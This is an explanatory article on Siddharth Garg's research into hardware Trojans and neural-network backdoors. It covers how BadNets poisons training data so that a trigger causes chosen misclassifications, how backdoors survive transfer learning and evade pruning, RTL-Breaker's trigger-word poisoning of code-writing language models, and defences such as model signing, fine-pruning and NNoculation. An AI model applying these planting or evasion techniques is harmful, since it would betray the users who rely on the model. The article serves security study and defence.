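# Siddharth Garg on neural network backdoors and the security of AI-written code

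## Siddharth Garg and the risk of using models trained by others

Siddharth Garg is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. Garg studies the risks of depending on computing systems that users did not make and cannot fully inspect, such as chips from an outside factory, machine-learning models trained by another party, and code written by AI. One of Garg's main subjects is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) called a neural network with a backdoor a BadNet. In *BadNets*, they built a model for reading American road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. Without the note, the model read signs about as well as an ordinary one.

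Garg came to machine learning from hardware. After degrees at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Stanford, Garg earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2009 with a thesis on how small manufacturing variations affect digital chips. After four years as an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo, Garg moved to NYU in the fall of 2014 and became a full professor in the fall of 2025, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's profile *Siddharth Garg*. Garg's research has since broadened well beyond chips. ML Anthology's list *Garg, Siddharth* includes work on fairness in classifiers, hiring bias in language models and ways to run a model on private data without disclosing it. Garg also led the work on VeriGen, a language model that writes Verilog, the language engineers use to describe circuits. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024), a paper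 with Garg among its 13 authors, tested five language models on 200 challenges from security contests.

Garg co-wrote *BadNets* and the work on fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons idle on ordinary inputs and then briefly retrains the model on clean data. Garg also co-wrote "Lost at C", a study of programmers working with a code assistant. Hammond Pearce, Baleegh Ahmad, Benjamin Tan, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Ramesh Karri wrote an earlier study of AI-written code, "Asleep at the Keyboard?" (2021). Garg is not an author of that paper but works closely with several of them.

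### Chips from a factory one does not trust

Most semiconductor companies cannot afford to make their own chips. They send their designs to one of a few advanced factories, called foundries, often in another country. The foundry has the whole design, and the chips it sends back are very hard to inspect internally.

In the interview *Ensuring Chip Integrity*, Garg (2016) described what can go wrong when a foundry makes a designer's chips. The foundry might make extra copies and sell them on the black market, or sell defective parts under the designer's name. Worst, someone at the foundry might change the circuit, an attack called a hardware Trojan. Garg gave an example from other researchers, who had made a tiny change to a processor's blueprint so that a particular sequence of instructions gave an ordinary program full control of the machine. Chipmakers test for accidental faults, but a saboteur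 can design a change that stays inactive during testing and switches on only after the chip has been in use for some time.

One answer is split manufacturing, in which the designer divides the circuit into two or more parts, sends each to a different foundry, and has a trusted facility join them. Garg compared the parts to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. A foundry with one piece cannot copy the whole design, and its staff will struggle to work out where a small change would do the damage they want. Popular Science's *The Man Who Defends Hardware From Hackers* (2016) presented this as Garg's solution, but noted that the idea of dividing up a chip was older. *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013), which Garg co-wrote at Waterloo, added new mathematics in the form of a measure called k-security. According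 to NYU's *Hardware Security*, a page by Garg's group, it was the first formal, quantitative measure of how much protection a given split provides.

Splitting makes sabotage harder but does not detect it. To detect it, Garg worked with the computer scientists Michael Walfish and abhi shelat on what they called verifiable chips. Such a chip returns a mathematical proof with each answer, and a second chip, made by a less advanced foundry that the designer trusts, can check the proof. If a Trojan changes the answer, the check fails, however well the Trojan is hidden. In 2016 Garg said that the overhead was still high.

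Garg himself drew the comparison between foundries and model trainers, at least in outline. In the talk abstract *Building Trustworthy Computing Systems*, Garg (2020) asked how users can know that their computers work "privately and correctly", and gave two reasons for doubt: an offshore foundry might alter a chip, and a cloud provider hired to run expensive computations, above all the training of neural networks, might not be trustworthy. The abstract only sets the two problems side by side, but in both the customer specifies a product, a stranger makes it, and ordinary testing cannot rule out a change that lies dormant until a signal arrives. The user of a model does have one advantage, because a trained network is a file of numbers that its owner can change, whereas a flaw in hardware, as Garg stressed in 2016, is "baked in" and may be impossible to patch.

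Proofs of correct computation give only partial protection when applied to neural networks. In 2017, Garg and two co-authors proposed SafetyNets, a system in which a cloud server proves to a customer that it has run a model correctly. This protects against a provider who secretly substitutes a cheaper model or alters the results. It doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the customer handed it over. Running that model correctly would still produce a valid proof, so the customer still has to ask who trained it.

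### What a neural network is, and why people let others train it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the input to a network that reads handwritten digits is the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image. The output is ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

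Between input and output lie layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. For layer $i$, with weights $w_i$, constants $b_i$ and non-linear function $\phi$, the calculation is

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer. The number of layers, their sizes and the choice of $\phi$ make up the architecture. The weights (from here on the word includes the constants) fill that plan in, and they decide what the network does. Two networks with the same architecture and different weights can do entirely different jobs.

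Training is the search for good weights. The trainer starts with a large set of examples and their correct answers, then repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Since a network can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, developers measure its accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples with known answers that they keep out of training. The network's rule for recognising a 7 is spread over a very large number of weights rather than written down anywhere, so a person who reads through them will find neither that rule nor a second one that someone has added.

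In an expanded journal version of the BadNets paper, published in 2019, Gu, Liu and colleagues wrote that training an image-recognition network takes weeks of computation on many processors, more computing power than most individuals and some businesses have. One alternative is to rent it from a cloud service run by a company such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The customer uploads a design and training data and gets trained weights back. As evidence that many researchers did this, Gu and colleagues pointed to Amazon's price for a machine with 16 graphics processors, which rose to its maximum of 144 dollars an hour two days before the deadline of a large machine-learning conference in 2017.

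The other way is transfer learning, in which a user downloads a model trained for one task and adapts it to a related task by retraining part of it. This works because the early layers of an image network detect edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any picture. Retraining the rest may take a few hours on a single graphics processor. Websites such as the Caffe Model Zoo and the Keras library offered such models for free. Both practices were spreading in 2017, according to a press report that the NYU Center for Cybersecurity excerpted in *Even Artificial Neural Networks Can Have Exploitable ‘Backdoors’* (2017). "In general it seems that no one is thinking about this issue," Dolan-Gavitt said there.

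Chip designers, whose reliance on foundries worried Garg, now also face the risk of using models trained by others. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), a survey, describes RTL-Breaker, an attack framework aimed at language models that write circuit designs. The attacker plants examples in the public code used to train such a model and ties them to rare words such as "secure" or "robust". When an engineer's request contains one of these words, the model may produce a circuit containing a Trojan, or just a bad circuit, such as a slow type of adder instead of a fast one. The slow adder still adds correctly, so checking its sums will not reveal the problem.

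### What the user can check and what the attacker wants

Security researchers begin with a threat model, which states who the parties are, what each can do and what the attacker wants. The threat model in *BadNets* has two parties, a user who wants a network and a trainer who supplies it, and covers two scenarios.

In the first, the user outsources the training completely. The user fixes the architecture $F$ and sends it to the trainer with the training data. The trainer returns a set of weights, $\Theta'$. The user does not fully trust the trainer and so runs a test: the user measures the accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ of the returned network on a validation set, $D_{valid}$, that the trainer has never had, and accepts the network only if

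$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*.$$

The target $a^*$ might come from experience with similar tasks, from a simpler model that the user trained in-house, or from the contract with the trainer.

The attacker is the trainer, or someone who controls the training, and can add examples with false labels to the training data (a form of data poisoning), change the settings of the training procedure, or set weights by hand. The attacker can't change the architecture, because the user chose it and would notice an extra component, so whatever recognises the trigger has to fit inside the weights.

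Let $\Theta^*$ be the weights that honest training would have produced and $\Theta^{adv}$ the weights that the attacker returns. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equal 1 if an input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The attacker then has two goals. The first is to pass the user's test:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*.$$

The second concerns every input $x$ for which $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$:

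$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \ne \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x).$$

Here $\arg\max$ picks the label with the highest probability, and $l(x)$ is the label the attacker's network gives. Whenever the trigger is present, the attacker's network gives a different answer from the one an honestly trained network would give. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses that answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer is enough.

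The acceptance test checks only the first goal. It measures the fraction of validation examples the network gets right, and those examples are all ordinary ones, with $\mathcal{P}(x) = 0$. The second condition does not apply to these inputs, so two networks that agree on all of them but disagree on every input with the trigger will get exactly the same score. A stricter $a^*$ or a larger validation set of the same kind would not help. Even if 5 images in a set of 10,000 happened to show a sign with a yellow note on it, the backdoor could lower the score by at most 0.05 percentage points, which no user would notice.

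Only the attacker knows the trigger, so the user cannot test for it directly. The user cannot try every possible trigger either. A patch of three by three pixels in 256 shades of grey can take about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ forms, even without counting where it could appear in the image.

The test does catch cruder attacks. Gu and colleagues discussed earlier work by Shen and co-authors on models that many users train jointly. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the training data could make such a model misclassify a chosen category 99% of the time. But the errors occurred on ordinary inputs, so a validation set would probably have exposed them before anyone used the model. A backdoor causes errors only on inputs that the user has no reason to try.

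In the second scenario, the user downloads a trained model from an online library, checks it on whatever validation data is available, and adapts it by transfer learning. In the journal version, Gu and colleagues list three things the attacker needs. The downloaded model must be accurate on its original task, or nobody would pick it. The adapted model must be accurate on the user's new task. And the adapted model must still give wrong outputs when the trigger appears, even though the user has retrained part of it on clean data. This is harder for the attacker than full outsourcing, where the weights don't change after delivery. But the attacker no longer needs to be hired and can instead put a model where strangers will download it.

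### Backdoors and adversarial examples

In 2017 most security research on neural networks dealt with a different weakness, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The network's trainer did nothing wrong, and the attacker exploits errors left by ordinary training. Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". With a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the model before the user receives it.

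Researchers have attacked road-sign recognition in both ways, and the attacks differ in practice. Evtimov and co-authors had to search for sticker patterns that would make an honestly trained network misread a stop sign, because only certain patterns work, and which ones work depends on the network. The maker of a BadNet picks the sticker first and trains the network to respond to it, so the sticker can be as unremarkable as a Post-it note. However, this attacker needs access to the training or the model file, while an adversarial example requires only control over the input.

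Later classifications still separate the two. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the input to a finished model, from poisoning attacks, which interfere with its training, according to a summary in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to detect properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently. A network that outputs "speed limit" when it detects a yellow square is doing the same kind of thing as one that outputs "stop" when it detects a red octagon.

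## How BadNets hides a backdoor in a neural network

A dishonest trainer who could redesign the network could easily add a backdoor. One part could classify inputs correctly, a second could give the wrong answers, and a third could detect the trigger and select which answer to output. But the user has fixed the architecture, so *BadNets* tested whether a trainer can get the same behaviour by changing only the weights. The 2019 journal version by Gu and colleagues reports experiments on handwritten digits, American road signs, and a road-sign model retrained for Swedish signs.

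### Teaching a network a second rule

The digit network was a standard one for MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds wherever a particular pattern appears, such as an edge. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the previous layer's entire output. When trained without a backdoor, the network got 0.50% of digits wrong.

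The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image or, in other runs, a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary images, so none would set off the backdoor by accident.

They then poisoned the training data. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to each copy, gave it the label they wanted the network to produce, and put the copies in with the originals. Ordinary training looks for weights $\Theta$ that make the total error over the training set $D$ small. Poisoning adds a second sum:

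$$\min_{\Theta} \sum_{(x,z) \in D} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x), z) \; + \sum_{(x,z) \in D_p} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(\tau(x)), l(x)).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far an output is from a label, $z$ is the correct label of image $x$, $D_p$ is the set of images the attacker copied, $\tau(x)$ is the copy with the trigger, and $l(x)$ is the attacker's label for it. A network that ignored the corner would give an image and its copy the same label, which would be wrong for one of them. Both sums are small only if the network classifies the digit correctly when the corner is dark and outputs the attacker's label when the corner is bright. Training produces a trigger detector in the same way that it produces edge detectors, so the attacker doesn't need to design one.

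In the simplest attack, the trigger makes the network read one chosen digit as another. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs of digits. Error on images without the trigger stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger, with the highest failure rate for 1s meant to be read as 5s.

A more demanding attack shifts every digit by one, so that a 3 with the trigger becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5. The network still has to recognise the digit, because it can't give the same answer every time it detects the bright pixel. This BadNet had an error of 0.48% on clean images, slightly lower than the honestly trained network's. On triggered images, it failed to give the attacker's intended answer only 0.56% of the time.

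Gu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned training images, using 10%, 33% and 50%. As the share rose, the backdoor worked more reliably, but errors on clean images became more common. The attack succeeded even at 10%, the smallest share they tried, so the experiment does not show how little is enough. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in face-recognition systems with about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, or less than 0.01%, and the attack worked more than 90% of the time. Their attacker did not know the model and could not see the rest of the data. The attacker in *BadNets* controls the whole training run and sometimes needs to, because in some of the digit attacks training converged only after Gu and colleagues changed settings such as the step size.

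### Stop signs that become speed limits

For the road signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects in a photograph and then classifies each one. They trained it on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. They scaled the trigger to the sign, using the sign positions marked in the data set, but did not tilt it to match the sign's angle. They poisoned the data in the same way as before, labelling stop signs that carried the trigger as speed-limit signs.

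| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| BadNet, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| BadNet, bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| BadNet, flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked, but it is less clear how well they were hidden. Gu and colleagues write in their introduction that the yellow square backdoor lowers clean accuracy by less than 1%, and the average did fall by only 0.7 percentage points. The average rose slightly with the flower but fell by 2.9 points with the bomb.

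The averages also hide a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs. All three BadNets did worse than the honest network on these signs, and the one with the bomb trigger did worse by 12 percentage points. Gu and colleagues comment only on the averages. A user who required 85% accuracy overall would have accepted all three models, though one who also had an honest model and compared results for each kind of sign might have become suspicious.

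In a second version of the attack, the trigger makes the network pick a wrong label at random. As a control, Gu and colleagues also showed the triggered images to the honest network. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because a yellow square covers part of the sign. The BadNet's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%, far more than covering part of the sign can explain.

They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The BadNet labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, and the 95% is the probability the network assigned to its own answer, not a success rate. Still, the test showed that a backdoor trained on squares pasted into images by software could also respond to a physical note.

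### Backdoor neurons

Gu and colleagues then looked for the backdoor inside the networks. In the digit BadNets, some filters in the first layer seemed to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign BadNets. They think this is partly because the signs and the triggers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so a small fixed filter cannot detect the trigger.

The backdoor was visible in the last convolutional layer instead. For each neuron there, BadNets compared the average output over clean images with the average over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger had no visible effect on the others. Researchers call these three groups backdoor neurons. Defenders can look for them, and the fine-pruning defence targets them by removing neurons that are idle on ordinary inputs.

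Gu and colleagues write that these neurons fire "if and only if" the trigger is in the image. Averages cannot show that this holds for every image, and their last experiment suggests it is not quite true.

### What survives retraining on Swedish signs

The last experiment tested the transfer learning scenario. A user downloads the American BadNet and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five categories. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

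The backdoor neurons survive retraining because they are in a layer that the user does not retrain. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons fired when they showed the Swedish network signs with the trigger. But retraining erases the connections that turned this signal into a particular wrong answer. The new layers are trained only on clean images, in which the signal is rare or absent. The attacker can still expect the trigger to cause more errors, but can no longer choose which wrong answer the network gives.

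On Swedish signs with the trigger, the network adapted from the BadNet scored 61.6%, modestly below the 70.2% scored by a network adapted from an American model without a backdoor. On clean signs, the retrained BadNet scored slightly higher than the other network, 74.9% against 72.7%, so the user would have had no reason to reject it.

In the abstract, Gu and colleagues report a much larger loss of 25%. To get it, the attacker also has to multiply the incoming weights and constants of the backdoor neurons by a factor $k$ before publishing the model.

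| Swedish network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| BadNet, not amplified | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| BadNet, $k = 10$ | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| BadNet, $k = 20$ | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| BadNet, $k = 50$ | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| BadNet, $k = 100$ | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The 25 points are the gap between the honest network's 70.2% and the BadNet's 45.1% at an amplification factor of 20. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but their own table shows a larger one. Clean accuracy fell to 68.3%, which is 6.6 points below the BadNet before amplification and 4.4 points below the honest network. A user with no honest network for comparison might still accept 68.3%, but the attack is easier to notice than they suggest.

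The loss of clean accuracy also says something about the backdoor neurons. The non-linear function in that layer, $\phi$, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so for any positive $k$

$$\phi(k(wa + b)) = k\,\phi(wa + b).$$

Amplification therefore multiplies the output of an active neuron by $k$ and leaves an inactive one at zero. Amplifying neurons that are inactive on every clean image would have no effect on accuracy for those images. Amplifying the backdoor neurons by a factor of 100 lowered clean accuracy by more than 15 points, so at least some of them must also respond to ordinary Swedish signs. A defender who removes only the neurons that are inactive on clean images might miss some of the backdoor neurons.

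### From small classifiers to today's models

The digit network has fewer than 300,000 weights and ten possible answers, and the American road-sign network has three categories. Current language models have many billions of weights and write text and code. The basic argument about poisoning does not depend on a model's size or on images, because a model will tend to learn any signal in its training data that reliably predicts a different answer. Several of the more specific findings may not apply to language models.

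The backdoor's success rate on traffic signs is easy to measure by counting how many stop signs the network classifies as speed limits. No single percentage would cover the harm from a backdoored model that writes programs, because it could do harm in many ways, some of them hard to recognise as wrong.

The backdoor was in the first layer of the digit network and the last convolutional layer of the road-sign network, so there is also little basis for predicting where it would be in a much larger network of a different design, or whether a few identifiable neurons would carry it.

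The Swedish experiment also tests only mild retraining, because the user left the layers with the backdoor neurons unchanged. Developers of language models often continue training all the weights, in several rounds, and *BadNets* does not test this. An outsider also could not supply 10% of the text that a large model learns from. Chen and colleagues needed 50 images, which suggests that an outsider might not need such a large share, but they attacked face-recognition systems. Only experiments on language models could show whether the same is true of them.

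### Who was first

Work on hidden behaviour in neural networks predates *BadNets*. Geigel (2013), of the Polytechnic University of Puerto Rico, built what he called a neural network Trojan, which hides a malicious program in the network's weights and releases it when a specific input arrives. The attack needs a compromised data set and modified code around the network that runs its output as instructions. It targets the computer, whereas a BadNet does harm through its wrong answers and needs no hidden program or modified code.

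In 2017 several groups arrived at similar attacks that make a neural network give wrong answers. Gu and colleagues posted the first version of *BadNets* on 22 August. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) followed in October and considered a network bought from a dishonest vendor. Like Garg, Liu and colleagues came to the problem through hardware Trojans. Their trigger is a kind of input the buyer would never test, such as the face of a spy whom the network accepts as an employee. Chen and colleagues published their attack in December and described *BadNets* as concurrent work.

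*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, a technical report from Purdue University by Liu, Ma and colleagues, is dated only 2017, so it may have come before or after *BadNets*. Its attacker has a finished model that someone else published, but not the training data. The attacker picks a neuron inside the model and creates a trigger by adjusting the pixels in a small area of an image until that neuron responds strongly. The attacker then constructs artificial images to replace the missing training data and retrains the later layers so that the neuron leads to the chosen answer. This attacker doesn't need to control the original training, but can't use any sticker as the trigger, as the maker of a BadNet can, because the trigger's appearance depends on the model.

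Later accounts differ on who gets the credit. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* credits 2017 work by "Liu et al.", which could be either the October paper or the Purdue report. The survey's description of mixing a few malicious samples into the training data fits the October paper better, because the Purdue attacker never has that data.

In the journal version, Gu and colleagues make the narrower claim that they were the first to show that a backdoor can survive transfer learning. The dates support this, because the 2017 version of *BadNets* already included the Swedish experiment and the Purdue technical report had nothing comparable. But they also write that the Purdue group and Chen and colleagues studied only fully outsourced training, which is wrong about both. In the work by Chen and colleagues, the attacker only adds images to the data and never controls the training. The Purdue group tested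 transfer learning in the conference version of *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018). They put a backdoor in a model that guesses people's ages and retrained its last layers to recognise gender. On faces with the trigger, the retrained model scored 56.0%, not far above chance, while a model adapted from one without the backdoor scored 74.8%.

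## Checking, signing and repairing models from outside sources

In August 2018, NYU announced a three-year, $900,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation for tools to find flaws in neural networks, including backdoors. The grant went to Garg, Dolan-Gavitt, Anna Choromanska of NYU and Suman Jana of Columbia University. Garg said in NYU Tandon's *Seeking a New Element in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that ordinary software comes with ways to test, debug and verify it, but "there's nothing analogous for AI systems". Dolan-Gavitt added that developers needed to know when they had tested a system enough to deploy it.

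The 2019 version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Garg and colleagues, proposes two lines of defence. Websites that host models should adopt the protections that software distributors already use, so that users get the file the trainer published. Researchers should also find ways to detect or disable backdoors in models from untrusted trainers, which the paper calls the harder task. According to *Secure Machine Learning*, a page by Garg's group at NYU, *BadNets* also helped motivate TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA.

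Garg returned to the subject in a public lecture in October 2020, NYU CUSP's *Can I Trust my AI?*, which covered attacks on systems for driving, medical diagnosis and biometric identification. Garg's views on the model supply chain otherwise appear mainly in research papers, nearly all with several co-authors.

### The audit of Caffe and Keras

Gu and colleagues wanted to know how an attacker might get a BadNet onto a user's computer, so they examined two popular sources of trained models. A page in the Caffe Model Zoo was supposed to give a download address for the weights and a hash of the file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. It changes if the file changes, so users can check their download by comparing its hash with the one on the page.

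Of 27 model pages, 20 listed no hash. The page for a popular model called Network in Network listed a hash that did not match the file. The page had 63 stars and 25 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch, so apparently nobody was checking. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. Caffe provided a script that checked hashes automatically, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users probably downloaded the files by hand.

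Keras downloaded weights automatically and its code included a hash for each model, but a bug made it skip checking the downloaded file against the hash. Gu and colleagues replaced one hash with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug to the developers. With either library, someone who broke into the server that held the weights, or intercepted an unencrypted download, could have substituted a BadNet. The audit found no evidence that anyone had done this.

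### What a signature proves

A hash published on a web page doesn't protect a file from an attacker who can edit both the page and the file, because the attacker can replace both the hash and the file. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a signature for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since.

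Signatures help most with downloaded models, where they stop a third party from swapping the file and record who published it. They add little when a user hires a trainer directly, because the user already knows who supplied the weights. In either case, a valid signature does not show that the key holder trained the model honestly. The signer may have deliberately trained a BadNet or unknowingly used data that someone else poisoned.

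Model publishers now have a common standard for signing their models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) describes a format developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. According to OpenSSF, the format works for models of any type and size. It accepts several kinds of key. One option is a self-signed certificate, which only the publisher vouches for, so the user still has to find out whose key it is.

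Adoption of model signing was only partial by 2026, so someone who downloaded a model could not count on finding a signature. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that it has also built signing into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, where it was experimenting with ways to make signing easier. But OpenSSF also warns that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site, indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended to train. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts*, published in March 2026, sets out levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing and lists further standardisation as future work.

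### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who distrusts the trainer needs a different kind of protection. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried to remove backdoors without first establishing whether a model had one. They relied on the finding in *BadNets* that some neurons respond to the trigger and are idle on ordinary inputs. The defence has four steps:

1. The user runs clean inputs through the model and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
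2. The user removes the neuron with the lowest average, measures the model's accuracy, and moves on to the next lowest.
3. The user stops when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, such as 4%.
4. The user briefly retrains what is left on clean, correctly labelled examples, a process called fine-tuning.

Pruning first removes neurons that are idle on all inputs, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, which stops the attack. After that, it starts to remove neurons that the model needs for its ordinary task. In tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, the attack's success rate dropped sharply once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. The user can't see this drop without knowing the trigger, so they keep pruning until accuracy suffers.

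Pruning alone cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. But an attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that the same neurons handle both ordinary inputs and the trigger. When the face-recognition model was attacked this way, pruning disabled the backdoor only after accuracy on ordinary inputs had fallen below 23%, which would make the model useless.

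Fine-tuning alone has a different weakness. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. For a neuron with output $y = \phi(wa + b)$, that quantity is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\,\phi'(wa + b)\,a,$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$. Since $\phi$ turns every negative sum into zero, its slope there is also zero. A neuron that is idle on every clean example therefore keeps its incoming weights, however long the user trains on clean data. If the attacker has instead put the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also use, fine-tuning does change them. Pruning and fine-tuning thus make up for each other's weaknesses, as the attack success rates show.

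| System | Attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised accuracy on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues called the defence "fully effective", which is too strong for the traffic-sign attack. They point out that any wrong answer counted as a success in that attack, and they measured success as the share of clean accuracy lost when the trigger was present. By the same measure, the honestly trained network in *BadNets* lost only about 9%, so a loss of 29% or 37% after fine-pruning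 suggests that part of the backdoor survived.

The defence takes little computing time. Fine-tuning the speech network took less than an hour, while its standard design, AlexNet, can take more than six days to train from scratch. The defence requires data that the attacker has not touched. A company that outsourced only the computation will have such data, but someone who downloaded a model because they lacked data may have very little.

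Liu and colleagues also did not guarantee that fine-pruning would work against every attacker. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and a clever attacker might find weights from which brief training leads to another network that still has the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning only on convolutional networks.

### Repair after deployment

Some BadNets resist pruning. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), with Garg as last author, reports several in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning those neurons lowered accuracy on clean inputs, and retraining could not restore it.

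NNoculation therefore skips pruning. The user first retrains the model on clean images with random noise added, which reduced the attack's success rate but in one case left it at 43%. The user then runs both the original and the retrained model and sets aside every input they classify differently, since many of these will contain the trigger. Another network learns from 200 such images how to add the trigger to clean images. The user gives these new images their correct labels and retrains on them.

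On eight test backdoors, the full procedure cut the attack's success rate to below 4% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points. One backdoor activated only when two triggers appeared together. That attack still succeeded 42% of the time after fine-pruning, but only 2% of the time after NNoculation.

The last stage works only if the attacker keeps using the trigger. In the main tests, 20% of incoming images contained it. An attacker might target a face-recognition system repeatedly, but one who wants a car to miss a stop sign may need to succeed only once. Until the user has collected enough suspicious images, the only protection is the first round of retraining.

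### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

Fine-pruning and NNoculation worked against particular backdoors that researchers had built. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a user could ever be sure of detecting one. They considered classifiers with two labels, $-1$ and $1$, and a trainer who keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input $x$ into a slightly different input $x'$ for which the classifier $\tilde{h}$ gives the opposite answer:

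$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in feasible time can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier appreciably better than guessing.

They proved two kinds of result. The first applies to any model and has the attacker use digital signatures, so that only someone with the key can make an input that triggers the backdoor. A user who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This result doesn't cover users who can also inspect the weights.

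The second kind holds even if the user has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. But the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and a type of network with one hidden layer. They do not cover deep networks such as the road-sign model or language models. All the results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers widely believe such problems are hard but have not proved it.

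None of this rules out fine-pruning, which does not depend on detecting a backdoor. In Math Institutes' *Finding Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning*, Goldwasser's co-author Or Zamir compared the same approach to antibacterial gel, which people use without knowing whether they need it. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive the kind of further training used in fine-tuning.

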